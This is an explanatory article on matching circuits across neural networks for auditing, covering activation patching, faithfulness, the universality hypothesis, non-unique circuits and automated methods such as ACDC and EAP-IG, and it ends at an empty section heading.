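# Matching circuits across models to audit whether they share mechanisms

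## Circuits, and why models that behave alike may work differently

Circuit matching tests whether two neural networks produce the same behaviour by the same internal means. An analyst finds the small set of parts that carries out the behaviour in each network, pairs the parts across the two networks, compares how they connect, and then intervenes on them to test the pairing. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into procedures a person can follow. Some of the mathematics used in circuit matching comes from neuroscience, where researchers match neurons across maps of different brains.

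Matching circuits is useful for two auditing problems. A company may train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate one it has already examined, and want to know whether its findings also apply to the new model. Or a developer may retrain a model that misbehaved, see the misbehaviour stop, and want to know whether the parts that produced it are still there. Testing outputs cannot answer either question, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

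### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and revises these vectors layer by layer until the last one yields a prediction of the next token. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the revision at layer $l$, for the token at position $i$, as

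$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector, $a$ is what the layer's attention heads contribute, and $f$ is what its feed-forward block contributes. Most of the circuit literature calls that block an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron. Each part adds to the vector rather than overwriting it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. It works as a shared channel, because each part reads the stream as earlier parts left it and adds its own output for later parts to read.

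Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then writes a weighted average of the values at those positions into the stream. An MLP block works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a linear map, a non-linear function and another linear map. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token whose logit is $d$ higher than another's is $e^d$ times as likely.

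Much of the classic work on circuits used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes it as having 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each. Its 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks make 156 components. The model is tiny by present standards, which makes it practical to analyze part by part. Researchers write "head 9.9" for layer 9, head 9, counting both from zero.

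### Computation graphs and circuits

Because each component reads a sum of earlier outputs, an analyst can split the sum into its terms and ask which of them matter. This gives the computation graph. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses a version whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the logits, with an edge from each node to every later node. Two models with the same architecture have the same graph but differ in which edges carry anything relevant to a given task.

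A circuit is a small part of that graph that suffices for one task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define it operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They add that the circuit one finds depends on how one draws the graph, chooses the edges and measures success. Hanna and colleagues say a circuit is usually no more than 5% of the model. Some researchers use features as nodes instead of whole components. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, usually learned by an auxiliary network, that tends to represent one concept.

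The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The paper named this task indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model assigned the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

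Wang and colleagues traced most of this performance to 26 attention heads. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Other heads support this process, and a few make the right answer less likely.

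### One patching experiment

The main tool for finding which parts matter is activation patching, which replaces a part's activation with its value from another run to see how the output changes. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the interpretability library TransformerLens, demonstrates it on IOI. On one John-and-Mary prompt, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a difference of 2.74 that makes "Mary" about fifteen times as likely.

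The experiment needs three runs. In the clean run, the analyst runs the model on the original prompt and saves its activations. In the altered run (called "corrupted" in the literature), the analyst changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. In the patched run, the analyst uses the altered prompt again but overwrites the activation at one chosen place with the one saved from the clean run, then lets the rest of the computation proceed. In every run, the analyst measures the logit of the originally correct name minus the logit of the other name.

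The notebook averages over eight prompts, using each pair of names in both roles. This cancels a fixed bias: as Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, points out, GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about one logit whatever the sentence. The average logit difference is +3.55 in the clean run and −3.55 in the altered run. The score for a patch is the share of that gap it closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{altered}}{\text{clean} - \text{altered}}$$

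A patch that lifts the difference from −3.55 to 0 closes 3.55 of 7.10, and so scores 0.5.

When the notebook patches the residual stream one layer and position at a time, nearly all the recovery in early layers comes from the position of the second name. Around layers 7 and 8, it shifts to the final token. Patching single heads shows that 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 are among the heads that matter in these middle layers. Wang and colleagues had classed all three as S-inhibition heads. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored the values of the S-inhibition heads together and got full recovery (1.04).

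This is good evidence of where the information travels, but weaker evidence of what the model does with it. Nanda points out that heads in layers 7 and 8 might simply copy the repeated name to the end of the sentence, while later parts output whichever name differs from it, which would fit the residual-stream result equally well. The experiment also cannot reveal which parts of the model recognise that a name should come next, since both prompts call for a name.

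The choice of altered prompt affects which heads patching detects. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the subject, patching on logit difference detected one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every variant of the method found all three. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same prompt pairs on both. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also caution that the results are not evidence about prompts outside the tested distribution.

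### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing it with an uninformative value. Wang and colleagues found that the crudest choice, zero, gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the part's average output. They instead used the mean over a set of reference prompts, which preserves that average and removes only the information that varies between prompts. A third option is the part's activation on an altered prompt, which has the advantage of being a value the model actually produces.

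A part is necessary if ablating it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if restoring it in an altered run brings the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that a part can be one without being the other. Suppose component C gives the right output only when both A and B are intact. Ablating A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone in an altered run does nothing because B is still wrong. If C instead gives the right output when either A or B is intact, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but ablating A alone has no effect because B is still intact.

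Real models contain components that can compensate when others are removed. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads that normally do little took over their function. An auditor who ablates a component and sees no change therefore can't conclude that it was inactive.

Faithfulness measures sufficiency for a whole circuit. The analyst ablates everything outside the circuit $C$ and measures performance $m(C)$. With $m(\text{full})$ for the intact model and $m(\text{empty})$ for the model with everything ablated, faithfulness is

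$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

In the IOI study, $m(\text{full})$ was 3.56 and the circuit fell short of it by 0.46, so $m(C)$ was 3.10. If full ablation makes the two names equally likely, $m(\text{empty})$ is 0 and $f$ is 3.10/3.56, or 0.87. But if the ablation values came from prompts with the names swapped, $m(\text{empty})$ would be −3.56 and $f$ would be 6.66/7.12, or 0.94. Two faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of ablation.

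Hanna and colleagues explain that a circuit scores below 1 when it lacks some helpful edges and above 1 when it lacks edges that work against the task. They took the smallest circuit that reached 0.85. A high score does not show that the circuit contains everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect their circuit and the full model differently, and found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

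### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model, the parent, on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as helpful conversations or refusals of dangerous requests. Training starts from the parent's weights and usually keeps its architecture, so head 9.9 of the new model descends from head 9.9 of the parent, which gives an analyst an initial pairing. But the training signal depends on the model's outputs, and a small change that bypasses an old mechanism can produce the desired outputs just as well as a large change that dismantles it. Hanna and colleagues cite earlier findings that features stay similar after instruction tuning and that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits.

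Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Usually both models process the same text, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. Another form, which needs less compute, trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. Students tend to have fewer layers or heads than their teachers, so a student may not have a head 9.9. Unless the developer adds a loss term that compares internal activations, the student can use any mechanism that reproduces the teacher's outputs on the training text.

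### Same answers, different mechanisms

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a simple task, deciding whether a list of $n$ numbers is a permutation of 1 to $n$. For $n$ = 3, [3, 1, 2] is a permutation and [1, 2, 2] is not. One procedure sorts the list and checks that the result is 1, 2, 3. Another checks for duplicates, which works if only the numbers 1 to 3 can occur, because three entries with no repeats must then include each number once. Sun and Toneva built transformers that use each procedure, and all were at least 96% accurate.

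The two procedures agree on every list of numbers from 1 to 3, so no test confined to such lists can tell them apart. They disagree on the list [1, 2, 4]. Sorting gives 1, 2, 4, which does not match 1, 2, 3, so the answer is no. The duplicate check finds no repeats and wrongly answers yes, because it works only if every number is from 1 to 3, a condition the sorting procedure does not need.

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. The IOI circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary prompts. An extra mention of John, added as a control, did not cause this problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The extra mention of Mary should not affect a model that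 identifies the giver by grammar and ignores repetition, yet such a model could behave identically to GPT-2 small on ordinary prompts. It is plausible that models differ in this way, since Sun and Toneva cite analyses in which GPT-2 small and medium share one IOI circuit while the Pythia models, another open family, use a different one.

Auditors care about mechanism because they can't test every input, and comparing outputs only shows whether two models agree on the inputs tested. Evidence that the models share a mechanism gives some reason to expect them to agree on untested inputs too.

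### The steps of an audit

1. State the claim. Name the two models, the behaviour, the prompts and the kind of sameness at issue, and decide in advance what result would count against it.
2. Extract a circuit from each model, with the same prompts, the same ablation and the same faithfulness threshold. Repeat the extraction, since the search algorithms do not always return the same edges.
3. Pair the components. For a fine-tuned model and its parent, position in the network gives a starting point. Separately trained models need a pairing based on what the components do or how they connect.
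4. Compare the wiring under that pairing. A common measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number found in either. It punishes differences in size: if one circuit has four times as many edges as the other, the overlap cannot exceed 0.25.
5. Test the pairing causally, by intervening on matched parts and checking that both models respond alike. Overlap cannot replace this step. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were. Within each model the circuits differed in their edges, yet in all but the smallest model a core that most of the token groups shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.
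6. Report the verdict together with the prompts it covers, the faithfulness of each circuit, the variation between extractions and any interventions that failed.

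## Choosing which kind of sameness to test

An auditor who reports that two models "use the same mechanism" might mean that the same-numbered heads perform the task in both, that the components involved connect in the same way, that those components compute interchangeable things, or that both models follow the same procedure. Two models can be alike in one of these respects and differ in another, so the auditor has to choose which claim to test before extracting any circuits.

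### Five axes of correspondence

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows an approach from neuroscience. No two brains are identical, yet researchers generalise across them by comparing cells on properties such as function, connections and timing. An example from Trott's essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* shows why language models need something similar. Suppose a researcher finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M link adjectives to their nouns. If someone retrains the model from a different random seed, there is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this again, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Any claim that carries over to the new model has to rest on something else, and Trott proposes five candidates:

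- Functional: components in both models do the same job, wherever they sit. Knocking out the adjective-linking heads, for example, causes similar errors in each model.
- Developmental: the components appear at a similar point in training, such as after 2 billion tokens.
- Positional: they sit in similar places. This can mean the same layer number or the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model.
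- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way. An induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it, works with a head that attends to the previous token. A relational claim would be that both models contain this pair, connected in this way.
- Configurational: their weights or activations have the same geometry. For instance, heads with one function might always occupy the same region of weight space.

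Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The test covered Pythia models of 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters, with nine random seeds for each size and 16 checkpoints from each training run. Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through every checkpoint and scored each head $h$ by its average attention to the previous token:

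$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{p_2 + p_3 + \dots + p_n}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $p_i$ is the weight the head gives to token $i-1$ when processing token $i$. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. A head that always puts all its weight on the previous token scores 1.

In all four sizes, strong previous-token heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variance. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and ended up with stronger ones. The layer where they formed varied much more than the timing. In the 14M model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and across sizes there was little consistency beyond some tendency towards the middle layers.

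This test covers about the simplest kind of attention head, and Trott measured only where the heads attend, without intervening to find out what they contribute. Timing is also of limited use to auditors because most developers don't release checkpoints from the middle of training. Given the weak result for position, failing to find a mechanism in the same place in a separately trained model is poor evidence that it is missing.

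According to Trott, two circuits need to agree only on function to count as the same, though agreement on the other axes adds confidence. But one can define a function narrowly or broadly. If the criterion is "adds two numbers", every network that adds correctly will meet it, however it computes the sum.

### The universality hypothesis

An auditor can expect more findings to carry over from one model to another if models tend to learn the same things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," an idea that became known as the universality hypothesis. Their main example was curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular orientation, which they found in four image-recognition networks with different architectures.

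Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and described what better evidence would look like. Researchers would first have to show that the same features form in many models, not merely correlated ones. A fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, are different features that respond to many of the same pictures. Researchers would then have to find matching features over several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model. If universality holds in its strongest sense, they could compile something like a periodic table of features, but if it is mostly false, they will have to study each important model separately.

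In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. To test the two versions, they trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two reorderings, $a$ and $b$, the network must output the single reordering $ab$ that has the same effect as the two together.

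Their proposed algorithm relies on a representation, a rule $\rho$ that assigns each element a matrix so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c = ab$. A group has several basic representations, and a network can use one or add up the scores from several.

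Chughtai and colleagues examined networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four random seeds for each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. However, across 50 seeds on the five-object task, the networks differed in which representations they learned and in how many, despite having the same architecture and training data. The researchers took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

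Other researchers dispute even the shared algorithm. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reanalysed the same task and found almost no sign of the matrices in the weights. It proposes that the network instead counts how many cosets (shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one) contain both $ab$ and $c$. This count correlates with the trace scores, so some of the original evidence fits both explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argued that neither explanation fully accounts for the models' behaviour. Since experts can disagree about the algorithm in a network this small, an auditor should be careful about claiming that two language models share one.

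### Modular addition: two algorithms or one?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, provide the best-known evidence against universality. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, in which numbers wrap around after 58 as hours do after 12. Many networks placed the numbers around a circle, with $a$ at angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. Zhong and colleagues identified two ways of computing the sum from these positions.

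The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, as one does when working out what time it will be in three hours. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The resulting scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and the factor is zero. The same is true of 2 and 8. The algorithm therefore cannot distinguish the two sums, even though their answers are 8 and 10. Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three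 circles it got 91.4%.

The complete Pizza and Clock networks answered every sum correctly, so an auditor could try all 3,481 pairs of numbers without finding a disagreement. This makes them harder to tell apart than the two permutation checkers, which gave different answers to [1, 2, 4]. The networks differ in the logit of the correct answer, which in a Pizza network depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a score that is near 0 if distance explains nearly all the variation in that logit and near 1 if it explains almost none. Their example Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85.

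The architecture largely determined which algorithm emerged. Zhong and colleagues varied how much each network could rely on learned attention, as opposed to weighting all positions equally. Low settings produced Pizza networks and high settings produced Clock networks. The transition was fairly sharp, and it shifted as the networks got wider. Some networks may combine the two algorithms, and about two-thirds of the one-layer transformers did not arrange the numbers in circles. An audit of a distilled model therefore can't assume that the student uses its teacher's algorithm, because the two often differ in size or architecture.

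Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject the conclusion that the Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained models, grouped the neurons that respond to the same circle, and analysed the inputs to each group as a whole. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same disc, which is the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza algorithm does. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network more abstractly, as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders.

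Zhong and colleagues measured logits and gradients, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the inputs to the first layer of neurons. Networks can match on one and differ on the other. The difference in logits matters to an auditor who wants to know which sums a network answers with the lowest confidence, even if the neurons' inputs have the same shape.

Evidence from larger models is also mixed. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares how transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters judge which of two numbers is larger. The Qwen models all relied on a few localised attention heads, whereas in other families the relevant information emerged earlier and was spread over many components. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports more overlap between pairs of vision models, with a few hundred shared features typically giving 89–98% of the full circuit's accuracy in both. But that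 study compared learned features rather than heads, and its method fits one set of features to both models at once.

### One network, many valid circuits

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed that even a single network can have many incompatible explanations that all pass the usual tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues found that mechanistic explanations are not identifiable in this sense.

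They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tried every possible circuit as a standalone network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. Many readings are possible because XOR can be built from different combinations of gates. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" use different gates but always give the same output.

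Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so this approach did not single out one algorithm.

The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Large language models learn many tasks, so the counts from these toy networks may not be a good guide to them.

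The smallest circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour may not be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. Two parts, A and B, each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Either part alone reproduces the model's behaviour, and the two circuits are equally small. An analyst can test these circuits further by intervening on single parts. If the input is 0 and the analyst forces B to 1, the full model outputs 1, but a circuit containing only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both parts matches the full model under every such intervention. In a large network, though, finding a set of interventions that singles out one circuit is an open problem.

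In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) later found the same ambiguity in language models. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the IOI task, penalising overlap with circuits they had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both predicted the right name every time but shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Removing either circuit cut the model's accuracy to about 46%, so each appeared necessary as well as sufficient.

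These circuits only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, which is a loose standard. Chen and colleagues also tried another search method under two standards. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.064 when they only had to do the task, and 0.34 when they had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution. A stricter standard therefore reduces the ambiguity, but much of it remains.

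In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found something similar for individual neurons in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its main character, Simba, to Scar. Patching 12 selected neurons with their activations from a question about the main character usually changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

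### What this means for comparing two models

Suppose an auditor extracts one of Chen and colleagues' circuits from GPT-2 and the other from an exact copy of GPT-2. The circuits overlap by 4.1%, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the two models work differently. High overlap can also mislead, because circuits with identical wiring can do different things. For example, a neuron with two inputs may compute AND or OR depending on its weights.

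Whether "the circuit" in one model matches "the circuit" in another is not a well-defined question until the auditor chooses a level of description, which sets what counts as a part and which differences matter. To test a claim about wiring, the auditor needs several circuits from each model, to check whether circuits from different models differ more than circuits from the same model. For a claim about computation, the wiring can differ as long as the circuits are interchangeable.

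Whether two circuits are interchangeable has to be tested each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their differently wired copying circuits were interchangeable. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six models where the rules relied on different components, the tests detected the difference. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst makes when extracting a circuit, and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

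Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough for its purpose, such as predicting or controlling a model. This standard suits auditing if the auditor states the purpose. The table below starts from four such purposes. "Same algorithm" is the hardest claim to make precise. Sun and Toneva offer one definition, which they call interpretive equivalence.

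| Audit question | Claim to test | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do the heads that produced the parent's misbehaviour still work in the fine-tuned model? | Same parts: components in corresponding positions do the same job | Patching or ablating the corresponding components has similar effects in both models, on the same prompts |
| Did fine-tuning change how those heads connect? | Same wiring: paired components have the same connections | Repeated extractions from each model, with about as much overlap between models as within one |
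| Will a fix that acts on the teacher's internal activations work on the student? | Interchangeable computation: paired parts carry the same information and have the same effects | Matched interventions change both models' outputs alike, including on prompts not used to find the pairing |
| Will the student agree with the teacher on inputs nobody has tested? | Same algorithm: both follow one procedure, whichever parts carry it out | A stated procedure that predicts the results of interventions in both models, and tests on which rival procedures would give different results |

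## Extracting the two circuits and measuring how much extraction varies

An auditor who repeats extraction on the same model can get different edges, so comparing the wiring of two models requires using the same procedure on both and running it several times on each.

### Pruning edges one at a time

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, through a long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated that search with an algorithm they named ACDC. It starts from the full computation graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it removes the incoming edges one by one, replacing what each edge carries with the value from the altered prompt, and measures how far the model's predictions move. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when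 two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With $G$ for the full model and $H$ for the graph that remains, ACDC deletes an edge $e$ permanently if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

The analyst chooses the threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.001$, an edge is removed if its removal raises the divergence from 0.1000 to 0.1004, but kept if the divergence would rise to 0.1020. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the full model less closely.

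In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC cut about 32,000 edges down to 68, all of which earlier manual work had also found. But the search is slow because it runs the model separately for each edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours, roughly ten per circuit, to extract 75 circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

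Each deletion also affects the later ones. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first, because removing it changes nothing, and keeps the other, which is now needed. Conmy and colleagues saw the order of testing change the result in one of their experiments. They also found that ACDC tends to miss heads that work against the right answer. On IOI, it recovered these heads only with KL divergence and a very low threshold. The choice of ablation also mattered. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did badly when ablating with values from altered prompts but recovered the circuit perfectly when ablating with zeros.

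### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those thousands of runs with an estimate from calculus. Take an edge from component $u$ to component $v$. Let $z_u$ be the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z'_u$ its output on the altered one, and $L$ a loss that rises as the model does worse at the task. EAP estimates the effect of patching the edge as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

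This is the change in what the edge carries, multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. Scoring every edge takes one forward pass on the altered prompt, plus one forward and one backward pass on the original. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top $k$.

The estimate can fail badly where the loss is locally flat. Suppose a component's output equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger input. If the input is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, patching lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. If the loss is KL divergence from the unpatched model, every edge gets a score of zero, because the unpatched model matches itself exactly and the divergence is therefore at its minimum, where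 every slope is zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed the problem by averaging the slope over several blends of the two prompts. They called the method EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. If $s$ and $s'$ are the original and altered prompts as sequences of token vectors, and $m$ is the number of blends, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

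In the example, five evenly spaced blends could give inputs of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, so the average slope is 0.2 and the estimated effect is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The true effect is 1, so the estimate is still rough, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant. Five blends take about five times as much compute as plain EAP, which is still far less than one run per edge.

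On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. The gap was widest on tasks such as subject–verb agreement. EAP's circuits for that task were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they included heads with no incoming edges. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits chosen from real patching effects soon passed 0.8.

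Scoring each edge separately can also leave a circuit in disconnected pieces. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose ACDC for this reason. In their four larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. EAP-IG needed up to five times as many edges to recover half of the model's accuracy. In other work they cite, EAP-IG ranked best on average across a benchmark, so an auditor should check each circuit's faithfulness instead of relying on a method's reputation.

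Two other approaches avoid some of these problems. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. It adjusts all the edges together, so the value of one can depend on which others are present. In a 13-billion-parameter model, it found circuits that matched the model's performance with 0.04% of the edges. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use no altered prompts in *Beyond Patching*. They compute gradients over paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions that the gradients share. On twelve tasks in two small models, the results were comparable to or better than those of the EAP methods. However, the method ranks heads and MLP matrices, not edges, so it doesn't show an auditor how these parts are connected.

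### Making the extractions comparable

Extracting the two models' circuits with different methods can hide any real similarity between them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, a related method that replaces the gradient with another backward signal. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

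Both models should also get the same prompts with the same alterations and be able to do the task. In the study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Pythia-70m copied correctly only 30–67% of the time, depending on the tokens, and several of its results differed from those of the four larger models. A model that has stopped misbehaving is a harder case because it no longer shows the behavior that a circuit would have to reproduce.

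The auditor must also define edges the same way in both graphs. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, but 11,611 if each pair of components gets one edge.

A threshold of 0.001 may be strict in one model and loose in another, so the auditor should use the same rule to choose the threshold for each model and let the value differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001 on each model, using a general set of prompts. They discarded any threshold if another gave a smaller and more faithful circuit, then picked one from those left. Their choices ranged from about 0.00025 to 0.0016. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. That size difference alone could cap the Jaccard overlap between two circuits at between 0.33 and 0.5.

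### Heads, neurons or features

Attention heads and MLP blocks are the usual nodes in a circuit, but each is large enough to perform several functions. Two models might use the same block for different purposes, and a graph of whole components would not show the difference. Individual MLP neurons and learned features are finer-grained alternatives.

Li and Subramani compared these choices in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, IOI and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of nodes by attribution score as that example's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit with EAP-IG and whole components, but 3.9% with neurons.

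Neuron circuits hardly recurred from prompt to prompt, but they were much more specific to their task than circuits of heads and MLP blocks, which did recur. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For heads and MLP blocks, the difference was 0.7 points. Features in Gemma-2-2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tried them, gave similar results to neurons.

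Neurons that rarely recur across prompts provide little stable structure to compare. But neurons, like heads, keep their positions during fine-tuning, which is a practical advantage when comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent. Features come from an auxiliary network, so training a separate one for each model adds another source of variation, unless the two models share a single set of features. A reasonable plan is to compare the connections between heads and MLP blocks, then check whether the neurons inside matched components serve the behaviour in question.

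### Seventy-five circuits for one task

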